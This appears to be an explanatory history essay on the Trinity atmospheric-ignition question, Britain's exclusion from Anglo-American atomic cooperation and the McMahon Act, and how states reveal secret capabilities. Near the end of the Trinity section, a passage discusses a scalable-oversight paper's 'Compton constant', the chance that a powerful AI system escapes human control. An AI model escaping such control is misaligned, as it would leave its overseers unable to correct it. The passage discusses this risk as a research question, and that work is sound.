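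The Trinity bomb had a core of about 6 kilograms of plutonium inside 120 kilograms of ordinary uranium. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) gives a total yield of about 21 kilotons of TNT, including fission in the surrounding uranium. Other estimates over the decades have ranged from 18 to 21 kilotons, according to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021). Complete fission of one kilogram yields somewhat less than 20 kilotons, so roughly one kilogram of the bomb's material split. The bomb fell short of the requirement for igniting the atmosphere by a factor of about 100 million.

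The margin is smaller for the reaction that Bethe remembered Teller proposing, in which nitrogen turns into oxygen and carbon. These heavier products stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of 7 meters would be enough. It would contain about 1/540 as much air as the larger sphere, but heating it would still take the complete fission of more than 2,000 kilograms of fissile material, or 200,000 if only 1 percent of the energy reached the air. The safety factor is higher, however, because this reaction releases less energy than the one that makes magnesium.

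A very large explosion would also have cooled in another way. An X-ray leaving a big enough ball of hot air would probably hit an electron on its way out and gain energy, the reverse of the effect for which Arthur Compton had won the Nobel Prize. These collisions would drain the air's energy even faster, and the authors concluded that this would stop a reaction from spreading more than a few hundred meters.

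"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers reactions other than those between two nitrogen nuclei. An explosion over the ocean would throw up steam, whose hydrogen might react with nitrogen. The protons, neutrons and alpha particles from the first reactions might also hit more nitrogen. All of these turned out to add little. The paper is more cautious about the hydrogen bomb, which it suggests might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because less of its energy would escape as radiation.

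The report ends less confidently than its abstract. It says that some "less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility, and that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred meters might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It concludes that it was unreasonable to expect a nitrogen reaction to spread, but calls for more work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

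### The measurements at Oak Ridge

Wiescher and Langanke report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a particle accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. By then the United States was planning hydrogen bombs about a thousand times more powerful than the Trinity device, and some scientists worried that oxygen nuclei in seawater might fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody directly told the experimenters what the data were for.

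The nitrogen cross section turned out to be smaller than 2 barns and probably never reaches 1 barn. The energy supply is proportional to the cross section, so halving the cross section doubles the safety factor and raises its lowest value from 1.6 to more than 3. Wiescher and Langanke also point out that a nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times cooler than the 10 MeV case in the report. Nitrogen hardly fuses in air that cool.

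In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, published a more general analysis and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They also calculated that a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite seawater if it contained twenty times as much deuterium as it does. The largest bomb ever exploded, in a Soviet test in 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons.

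The hydrogen bomb program also supplied practical evidence that even fusion fuels, which are far easier to ignite than ordinary air, are hard to ignite. Bethe said that in 1942 the Berkeley group thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but later found this very difficult. *(Don’t fear) the strangelet*, an essay on the dangers of exotic physics, explains that even the best fusion fuel loses heat too quickly to ignite the fuel around it. Designers can build bigger hydrogen bombs only by adding separate stages, each of which traps the energy of the one before.

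This evidence is much stronger than the fact that the world survived the tests. If Trinity had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive today, so anyone who looks back on the test will find that the world survived it.

### The "three in a million" figure

The number that many accounts give for the risk the physicists accepted comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had shown more than about a three in one million chance of vaporizing the earth, but the figure came out "slightly less" and the work continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

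In Buck's account, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, and she gives no separate figure for the calculated risk. Later writers changed both the number and its meaning. The most recent version is in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on whether people can control AI systems more capable than themselves.

| Account | Figure | What it is supposed to measure |
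|---|---|---|
| Buck, 1959 | About three in one million | The highest risk that Compton would accept |
| Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, 1975 | Slightly less than three in one million | The calculated chance of ignition |
| Horgan's addendum | Slightly less than one in three million | The odds that Compton calculated |
| *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* | Less than three in 100,000 | Compton's estimate |

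The last two figures differ by a factor of about 90, although both go back to the same conversation.

Bethe rejected the number. He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and he replied to Dudley in the *Bulletin* that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." *Nautilus* raises another doubt about the interview, since many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. LA-602 does not explain where the figure came from, because it compares rates of energy gain and loss and never converts them into a probability.

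Compton may well have said something like this to Buck, perhaps to convey how small a risk he would have tolerated. It is very unlikely that anyone at Los Alamos calculated it. But Bethe's word "impossible" fits what physicists could show in the 1970s better than what they could show in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke judge that the scientists could not have completely ruled out ignition before the test because they lacked measured cross sections.

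### Whether the checking was good enough

Ord credits the physicists with taking the question seriously and putting some of their best people on it, which other teams might not have done. But he objects that secrecy kept anyone outside the project from reviewing the calculations, so a possible threat to all human life received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. He adds that the scientists wanted the bomb to work, which made them vulnerable to motivated reasoning. He also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that they had checked enough.

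Ord's strongest evidence that such people can be wrong is the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954. Los Alamos expected this hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. Lithium-7 contributed even more, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force, which greatly enlarged the area exposed to radiation. The designers had spent much longer on this calculation than their predecessors had spent on the ignition problem, and they knew more about fusion. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 percent, and he is not sure it was.

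He suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, and asked a separate group of atomic scientists to analyze the problem from the beginning, all without breaking secrecy. Both were practical, since the Chicago laboratory had many cleared physicists and its director already knew about the question. They would have required some of the physicists' time and an exception to compartmentalization.

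The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the scientists. It argues that some of the best physicists of their generation noticed an improbable danger in the middle of a war, stopped to calculate it and reviewed the results together, which is more care than people usually take in a race. The defense has merit, but Compton did not know the results, which shows that the review did not go very far.

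The size of the physical margin is a better defense. A threefold error like Castle Bravo's would have erased a safety factor of 1.6, but it would not have mattered for a bomb that was short of the necessary energy by a factor of 100 million. The physicists had also deliberately exaggerated the cross section, so their most likely errors overstated the danger.

Castle Bravo is a useful warning because its designers left out a reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for reactions they might have missed, but admitted they could not be sure they had found every way for the air to burn. Any overlooked reaction would still have had to overcome the repulsion between nuclei and the loss of energy by radiation. The physics behind both was already well understood in 1945, so the safety margin was probably real even before the Oak Ridge measurements.

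Secrecy may have made it easier for scientists to admit doubt. *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, includes a debate about an argument by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He compared the classified report LA-602 with a public safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. In his view, scientists who write for the public cannot admit any remaining uncertainty without endangering their funding, while those who wrote LA-602 could say plainly that some doubt remained.

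One commenter offered a different explanation, that a military project expected to get its money regardless of what was in the report. The comparison is also weak evidence about the decision to test, because the candid passage dates from 1946, after the Trinity test. Even so, Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and had good reason to call the matter closed, so the caveats he signed are more believable than his reassurances.

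### The chance that the argument is wrong

The disagreement between Bethe and Ord becomes clearer with a formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert calculates that a disaster is very unlikely, the result is the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The argument may contain a flawed theory, a poor model of the problem or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

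P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term of the sum is the risk if the argument holds, and the second is the risk if it fails.

Suppose that Bethe was right and a sound argument makes ignition impossible, so that P(X|A) is zero. Suppose also that the argument had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that with such a flaw the chance of ignition was 1 in 10,000. Then

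P(X) = 0 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. The whole of this risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them is equivalent to about 2,300 expected deaths, without counting the generations that would never have been born.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. Someone impressed by the physical margin might accept the 1 in 100 chance of a flaw but put the chance of ignition given a flaw at one in a billion, because several separate obstacles would all have to disappear. The total chance of ignition would then be one in 100 billion. Castle Bravo is evidence about P(not A), the chance that good physicists make a serious error. The missing factor of 100 million is evidence about P(X|not A), the chance that such an error would have mattered. Ord emphasizes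 P(not A) and the physicists' defenders emphasize P(X|not A), so they can agree about most of the facts and still disagree about whether the test was reckless.

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. They argue that a very small calculated probability is suspect whenever the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger. By the same reasoning, even if someone had calculated Buck's figure of three in a million, Compton could have learned little from it unless he also knew how likely the calculation was to be wrong.

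*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a very powerful AI system will escape human control, while acknowledging that the story about Compton is apocryphal. Its framework estimates this probability from how often a weaker AI system succeeds in supervising a stronger one. No known obstacle to losing control of an AI system is comparable to the energy needed to heat the air. The probability of losing control if the framework is flawed, P(X|not A), could therefore be large, and a flaw in the framework would matter much more than a flaw in LA-602.

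The risk would also recur with each new generation of systems, and according to the paper, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With a Compton constant of 1 percent each time, that chance would be about 90 percent after ten attempts and 37 percent after a hundred.

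## Britain's exclusion from the atomic partnership

In the summer of 1941, British physicists knew more than their American colleagues about how to make an atomic bomb. British scientists then helped to build the bomb, but in 1946 Congress made it a crime to share its secrets with them. Roosevelt and Churchill had signed two secret promises to cooperate during the war, but the senators who wrote the law had not seen either.

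### Britain's early lead

Peierls and Frisch worked on uranium because they had no clearance to join Birmingham's secret radar research. In their memorandum of March 1940, they calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium and would explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite. A month earlier, George Thomson's team in London had failed to start a chain reaction in natural uranium, and Thomson had decided the subject was not worth pursuing.

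The memorandum changed the government's mind and led it to set up the MAUD Committee under Thomson, which organized research at four universities. The committee's July 1941 report estimated that a bomb might be ready in as little as two years.

The British had also solved a problem that the Americans had not noticed. Ord explains that uranium absorbs slow neutrons most readily, so designers naturally thought of using them. But a slow reaction heats the uranium and drives it apart before much of it has split, and the bomb fizzles, so a bomb needs fast neutrons. The American program did not consider them for two years, until the British explained the problem and the solution.

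Britain sent the MAUD report to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at Birmingham, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Bush received the final report on October 3, in time for his meeting with Roosevelt six days later.

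On October 11 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill, suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill did not answer until December, and then offered only general assurances, so Britain let the offer of a joint project pass when its bargaining position was strongest. The British doubted American security, although a Soviet spy had already penetrated their own project. They also worried that the United States would withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave them to face the Soviet Union alone.

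### The Americans stop sharing

The Americans had pulled ahead by the summer of 1942. On July 30 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, code-named Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". He wanted to use it to negotiate a merger while Britain still had something to contribute.

Bush and Conant had already decided they could do without British help. They also suspected the British of commercial motives. Wallace Akers, the director of Tube Alloys, came from Imperial Chemical Industries, a large manufacturer that might profit from atomic power after the war. Stimson thought the United States was doing ninety percent of the work and should share no more than it had to. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only information it could use during the war.

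In excluding Britain, the United States applied compartmentalization to an entire country. By early 1943 the Americans were telling the British nothing about heavy water production, electromagnetic separation of uranium, the properties of plutonium, fast neutrons or bomb design. Britain retaliated by refusing to send more scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything.

British officials estimated what it would take to continue alone. A plant to separate a kilogram of uranium-235 a day might cost £50 million, and the project would need 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and a great deal of electricity. They did not expect to have a bomb in time to affect the war in Europe, and they unanimously advised approaching the Americans again first.

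Churchill raised Britain's exclusion with Roosevelt in Washington in May 1943. His science adviser, Lord Cherwell, told Bush that Britain wanted the information to make its own atomic weapons after the war, not for commercial reasons. Roosevelt agreed to a joint project but did not tell Bush. In July he wrote to Bush ordering him to renew full exchange, but Bush was in London and did not see the letter for ten days. Bush and Stimson therefore negotiated with Churchill on July 22 without knowing that Roosevelt had already decided in Churchill's favor. The agreement that followed did not contradict existing American policy on sharing information.

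### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement in Quebec on August 19, 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces its five articles.

Under the first term of the agreement, Britain and the United States would never use the bomb against each other. Churchill later admitted that this might look like a joke between close allies, but he had meant it to show that the agreement would last beyond the war.

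Under the second clause of the Quebec Agreement, neither Britain nor the United States would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over the most powerful American weapon, and it was the only part of the agreement that troubled Stimson. Congress would probably have refused it.

The third article of the Quebec Agreement prohibited Britain and the United States from giving others information about the project unless both agreed. In 1944 the Americans discovered that Britain had promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French patents. They objected, and Britain broke its promise to France in order to keep its agreement with the United States.

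In the fourth article, Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw from the work after the war. The stated reason was that the United States was spending more, and Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered fair. He gave up commercial claims he thought Britain could spare in order to get information about weapons.

The fifth article created the Combined Policy Committee in Washington to agree on the work, divide scarce materials and settle disputes. Its members were Stimson, Bush and Conant for the United States, two British representatives, and C. D. Howe of Canada. American and British scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully, but the committee would have to approve special arrangements case by case for the design and operation of large plants.

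Groves used the vague wording to keep information compartmentalized. British scientists who reached America on the day of the signing had nothing to do and went home. The exchange worked better from December 1943, and four members of the British team became group leaders at Los Alamos. But a joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, which was designing reactors, received no data from the production reactors at Hanford and no information on plutonium chemistry.

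The two leaders told very few people in their own governments about the agreement. Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that he had addressed a telegram about it to the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers who ran the war, but that an official had struck out the words "Tube Alloys" in red ink (Hansard, April 13, 1954). Clement Attlee, who had been deputy prime minister, recalled that the War Cabinet heard that an agreement existed but not what it contained. Ursula Kuczynski, a Soviet agent in Britain, reported the details to Moscow sixteen days after the signing.

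### The Hyde Park note and Britain's consent

Roosevelt and Churchill met again in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's estate in New York, and signed a private note rejecting Bohr's proposal. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the note also committed both governments to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat unless they jointly agreed to end it. This commitment was much broader than the Quebec Agreement, which had mentioned Britain's postwar interests only to limit them.

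Hardly anyone on the American side knew about the note. A few days later Roosevelt told Bush, in front of a British guest, that he favored complete exchange after the war, on the basis that the bomb "would be used jointly or not at all". Bush thought such close collaboration might be dangerous unless the two countries also considered the rest of the world, but he wrote in his memorandum of the conversation that he was too embarrassed to say so.

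The American copy then disappeared. When a British representative mentioned the note in June 1945, nobody in Washington could find it. Churchill sent Stimson a photograph of the British copy in July. Groves still doubted that the note was genuine until the American copy turned up years later in the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently filed it there thinking that tube alloys had to do with naval guns or boilers.

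The requirement for British consent was met in the summer of 1945. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) records that on July 4 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The committee took note of this in a single sentence. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* reports that no British Cabinet or Cabinet committee had taken part in any nuclear decision by then, so the consent was in practice Churchill's own.

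Britain approved the decision to use the bomb on Japan but had little influence over it. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009) dates the first joint mention of Japan to the Hyde Park note, sixteen months after the American Military Policy Committee had discussed Japan as a target. American officials had chosen the cities by July 1945, but they still asked for British approval, so the men who had made the agreement regarded it as binding while they were in charge.

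### The McMahon Act

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and British voters removed Churchill from office in July. On November 16, 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a short statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. A longer memorandum by Groves and Anderson promised full cooperation only in basic scientific research.

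The difference between the two documents soon caused a quarrel. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history by Arneson, recounts that Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. The American members of the Combined Policy Committee thought Britain too exposed to attack in a future war. They also pointed out that the new United Nations Charter required governments to register their international agreements. A new agreement would therefore become public just as the United States was trying to negotiate international control of atomic energy.

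In April 1946 Truman told Attlee that nobody had informed him that "full and effective cooperation" meant helping Britain to build plants, and that he would not have signed the statement if he had known. The Canadians had read the phrase more broadly. In a letter of April 29, published by the US State Department (1946), their embassy pointed out that Canada had given the Americans full information on all its atomic work during and after the war. Attlee replied in June that Britain had given up its own project during the war and was entitled to help in restarting it.

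Congress was meanwhile deciding who would run the American program in peacetime. The Army backed a bill that would have left the military with a great deal of control, and many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, offered an alternative. Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, describes McMahon's first bill as much freer and less secret, the kind of law the scientists might have written. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* notes that the bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries.

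The bill that Truman signed on August 1, 1946, was far stricter. It gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission control over "restricted data", which covered atomic weapons, the material that fuels them and the use of that material to generate power. Passing on such data could carry the death penalty. The law prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it made no exception for Britain or Canada. It took effect at the start of 1947. British scientists still working in the United States lost access even to papers they had written a few days earlier.

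### Britain's own secret bomb

On January 8, 1947, one week after the McMahon Act took effect, Attlee and five other ministers decided to develop a British atomic bomb. They met as a special committee, GEN 163, which never met again. According to the British Academy's chronology, the group left out Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the president of the Board of Trade. The two had argued the previous October that Britain could not afford £30 to £40 million for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had overruled them by insisting on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

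Cherwell had explained Britain's wish for a bomb to Bush in 1943, before the new law made an independent program necessary to get one. *What's the context* (2022), a British government history blog, reports that Churchill, speaking in Parliament in November 1945, treated a British decision to make atomic bombs as already settled, and that nobody challenged him.

Most of the Cabinet did not take part in the decision, and Parliament learned of it sixteen months later. By early 1948 the secrecy was hampering the work, and newspapers were printing rumors. On May 12 a member of Parliament asked the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, whether Britain was making enough progress on modern weapons. Alexander answered that the government was developing all types, "including atomic weapons". According to Hansard, when the member asked for more, Alexander said that giving details would not be in the public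 interest. The American press took no notice of the exchange.

Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Western Australia on October 3, 1952. Later that month, according to Hansard, the Labour MP Emrys Hughes complained that governments had spent well over £100 million on atomic research without Parliament's knowledge. Churchill, who was prime minister again, answered that he was content to follow the precedent of the previous government. Attlee's government had hidden the bomb's cost from legislators in peacetime, much as Roosevelt's had done during the war.

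### The senators discover the veto

After the McMahon Act passed, a new Joint Committee of Congress oversaw atomic energy. The US Department of Energy's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes how its members learned about the wartime agreements. At a closed session on May 5, 1947, they heard that American plants depended on uranium from the Belgian Congo and that half of it was going to Britain. Senator Tom Connally was astonished that the British knew how to make a bomb. On May 12 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, told them about the veto.

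Two Republican senators, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, were outraged and wanted to make Britain give up its share of the uranium in return for economic aid. Secretary of State George Marshall and his planning chief, George Kennan, refused to link the two. Kennan thought that if the trade became public, the outcry could destroy both the aid program and the chance of a deal on uranium.

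The United States needed a deal with Britain because American atomic plants could run at only a fraction of capacity without British uranium. It reached one with Britain and Canada on January 7, 1948. An American diplomat suggested calling it a *modus vivendi*, a term more often used for adversaries who have to get along, but the British and Canadians disliked the name.

| Subject | Quebec Agreement, 1943 | *Modus vivendi*, 1948 |
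|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb against others | Each country needed the other's consent | Neither needed consent |
| Britain's commercial use of atomic energy | Subject to the president's judgment | No American veto |
| Technical information | Full exchange on research, special arrangements for plants | Nine agreed areas, within the limits of each country's laws |
| Uranium | Committee divided scarce materials | All Congo ore for 1948 and 1949 to the United States, plus some British stocks if necessary |

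The negotiators recorded the new terms in the committee's minutes to avoid registering them with the United Nations. The new agreement was secret, like the one it replaced, and the British government had still not published it in late April 1954.

The exchange of information nearly collapsed within months. American scientists who visited Britain in the spring of 1948 reported that its planned reactors were meant mainly for plutonium. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought this changed everything, although British officials had told Washington in March that they were working on a bomb. That July a Commission official authorized Cyril Smith, an American metallurgist who was visiting relatives in England, to discuss the metallurgy of plutonium with British scientists. Strauss found the authorization letter on August 12 and alerted Hickenlooper. Officials telephoned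 and cabled until they reached Smith the next day, before he had visited the British laboratory, but the senators' trust in the program did not recover.

### Why Congress shut Britain out

When Churchill showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement in early 1952, McMahon said, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." Churchill reported the remark to the House of Commons when he made the agreement public on April 5, 1954 (Hansard). McMahon had also said publicly in 1952 that "a series of unfortunate circumstances" had kept the agreement from his committee in 1946.

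His ignorance was genuine, but his guess about what he would have done is doubtful. Vandenberg, Hickenlooper and Connally had all served with him on the committee that wrote the Act. When Vandenberg and Hickenlooper learned of the wartime promises, they demanded an end to Britain's rights. Relations with the Soviet Union had worsened by then, so the two senators might have reacted more calmly in 1946. But an honest account of the promises would have had to include the British veto over the American bomb, which any senator would have found hard to defend.

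Attlee rejected Churchill's suggestion that he should have made sure the senators saw the Quebec Agreement. He had assumed that the Truman administration would tell its own supporters. "How could I know?" he asked. His defense is reasonable because Truman's officials knew about the agreement and could have briefed McMahon in confidence, as Stimson had briefed seven congressional leaders in 1944.

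The second explanation is that the Americans wanted a monopoly. Hillsdale College's *Atomic Special Relationship* describes the Act as an attempt to make the monopoly permanent, but attributes the refusal to share research to a wider American unwillingness to lead the world jointly with Britain. The dates support part of this, because Truman refused to help with British plants in April 1946, more than three months before the Act, so Congress cannot have caused the refusal. Military planners expected Britain to be an ally in any future war, but they feared that an enemy would capture or destroy its atomic plants, and they wanted the uranium in America.

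Fear of spies helps explain why the bill became so much harsher in 1946. In September 1945 a Soviet cipher clerk, Igor Gouzenko, defected in Canada, and his evidence led to the arrest in early 1946 of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory. The case made it politically very difficult to share information with Britain. The danger was larger than Congress knew. Klaus Fuchs, whose spying at Los Alamos nobody had yet discovered, came to Washington with the British delegation for a declassification conference in November 1947. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who told the State Department about his country's bomb program in March 1948, was also a Soviet agent. But fear of spies does not explain why Truman had told Attlee that he never meant to promise the information.

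Officials who knew about the wartime promises had already decided not to honor them fully before legislators, unaware of the promises, wrote the refusal into law. Alan Nunn May's arrest gave both groups a respectable reason to refuse. If McMahon had seen the agreement, Britain might have won an exception for scientific research, but probably not for the plant designs it wanted most.

### The weakness of a secret promise

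Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that the question of ratification had never arisen in either country, because the agreement was too secret to reveal. It therefore bound the two leaders and the officials who knew about it, but it could not stop Congress from passing a law that contradicted it, and Congress had no reason to avoid doing so.

Secrecy also prevented Britain from defending its rights. While the McMahon bill was before Congress, a public protest would have revealed the agreement against the wishes of the US government, which Britain was trying to persuade. Herbert Morrison, a former Labour minister, asked Churchill in 1954 whether Attlee should have broken faith by publishing the agreement. Churchill himself had asked Truman to allow publication in 1951, and kept silent when Truman refused.

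The Hyde Park note was weaker still, because it depended on Roosevelt's memory and one misfiled sheet of paper. A public treaty would have survived his death, because officials in both countries could have found it and the new president would have known about the commitment.

Britain's uranium proved more useful to it than the promises the United States had signed. The Americans needed the ore and negotiated for it in 1947. Britain's veto over American use of the bomb also had some bargaining value, because senators badly wanted to remove it. Britain gave up both the ore and the veto for an exchange of information that American officials could restrict whenever Congress objected.

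Full cooperation returned only after Britain had built its own weapons. A 1955 agreement allowed a limited exchange of military information. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design in November 1957, a month after the Soviet launch of the first satellite had alarmed Washington. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act, and on July 3 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange nuclear information and materials for their mutual defense. It is hard to say how much the British test and the Soviet launch each contributed to this change. Unlike their wartime agreements, the two governments published this one, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' text includes amendments up to July 2024.

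## How governments chose when to reveal a secret capability

A secret weapon, like Britain's secret agreement with the United States, cannot influence anyone who has never heard of it. But an enemy who learns of the weapon can start to design a defense or build a copy. The officials in charge of the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft therefore usually revealed a little at a time, and they often chose the date for reasons unrelated to the enemy.

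### What secrecy costs and what it protects

*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) quotes George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, as saying, "There's no deterrence in a black program," meaning a secret one. The usual illustration is Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the Americans attack, but has not yet told them about it. According to Mahnken, the Soviet government later built a retaliation system called Perimetr and also kept it secret for some time.

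Secrecy can also hurt a weapon's users. In the 1860s the French developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secretly that their army had little chance to learn how best to use it, and it made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a weapon tends to perform badly if nobody has practiced with it under realistic conditions.

Most weapons, such as tanks, keep their value when an enemy learns about them, but a *clandestine capability* loses much of its value, usually because it exploits a weakness that the enemy can fix. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of the US Navy's success in the 1960s at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviets would respond, perhaps by building quieter submarines. A spy ring then gave the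 secret away, the Soviets did respond, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the advantage they had lost.

### Green and Long's theory

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state has more reason to reveal a secret capability during a long peacetime rivalry than in a crisis or a war, when surprise matters most. In peacetime a state also wants to convince its allies and opponents that it is strong, and this may be worth more to it than an advantage in a war that may never come. Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to give up such an advantage on purpose.

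They expect the decision to depend on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary is likely to respond. They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if it either has or could develop another way to do the same job, or doubts that the adversary can produce effective countermeasures. The table applies this to cases in Green and Long's 2017 article.

| American capability | Could the United States replace it? | Could the Soviets counter it? | Decision |
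|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking missile submarines, 1960s | Only slowly | Yes, for example with quieter submarines | Concealed |
| Canopy Wing, a program to disrupt Soviet military command, early 1980s | No | Yes, fairly easily | Concealed |
| Listening to Soviet air defense radio, 1983 | Yes | Only at great expense | Revealed |

After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration revealed American radio intercepts to show that Soviet officials were lying about the incident. The disclosure risked prompting the Soviets to change their radio procedures and encryption, but doing so would have been expensive, and the air defense forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

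These short cases illustrate the theory better than they test it. The information about Canopy Wing comes from East German intelligence. Green and Long describe the program as alleged and offer their explanation of the 1983 decision only as a possibility.

Their main evidence is a long case study of American efforts to find Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, which they say confirmed both predictions. By the 1980s the US Navy was no longer hiding its intentions. Ford and Rosenberg describe in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* how its strategy explicitly targeted those submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis. However, the case study covers only one kind of warfare in one rivalry. The theory also concerns when states choose to reveal a capability, which is a different question from whether they benefit from revealing it.

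In *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long, Allison and Herzog (2020) raise the danger of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other countries. Green and Long's two conditions concern the adversary's countermeasures and the owner's alternatives, and neither directly covers how easily a rival could build the same thing. Nobody had a defense against the atomic bomb in 1945, so disclosure could hardly make the bomb less effective, but it could help other countries build their own.

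### A hint to Stalin at Potsdam

Some American officials thought the United States should tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. One was Stimson, who attended the Combined Policy Committee meeting of July 4, 1945, where Britain consented to the attack on Japan. According to the minutes, quoted in a book extract published by Macmillan, he thought that saying nothing to the Soviets at Potsdam and then using the bomb soon afterward might seriously affect relations among the Allies.

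On the evening of July 24, Truman walked around the conference table and told Stalin, as casually as he could, that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. According to the State Department's *Editor's Note*, no official record of the conversation has turned up, so historians rely on what Truman and Secretary of State Byrnes wrote later.

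The Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note* points out that Stalin had known about the atomic bomb project three years before Truman did. Truman was therefore wrong when he wrote, on a photograph from the Potsdam conference now in the Truman Library, that Stalin "did not know what I was talking about".

Truman probably wanted to be able to say that he had informed an ally, without inviting questions. After the successful test on July 16, he had much less need of Soviet help against Japan. When he approved the public statement on the bomb later that month, he told Stimson to release it "not sooner than August 2", according to *Prologue Magazine*. The Potsdam Conference ended that day, so he may have wanted to avoid discussing the news with Stalin in person.

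Truman's remark to Stalin about the atomic bomb was a poor compromise between concealing and revealing it. The remark was too vague to impress someone who knew nothing about the bomb, and it told Stalin nothing new because he had known about the program for about three years. Anyone deciding how much to reveal has to estimate what the listener already knows, and Truman underestimated what Stalin knew.

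### The Smyth Report

The War Department published the Smyth Report, by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, on August 12, 1945, three days after the attack on Nagasaki. For secrecy, the Army left the intended title, *Atomic Bombs*, off the cover and planned to add it with a rubber stamp at the last moment, but forgot.

In a 1962 essay, *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled discussing the idea of a report with Arthur Compton and James Conant in the fall of 1943. He received the assignment in March 1944 and did not know until the end whether the report would be published. He noted that it was supported both by people who wanted to tell the public as much as possible and by people who wanted to tell it as little as possible.

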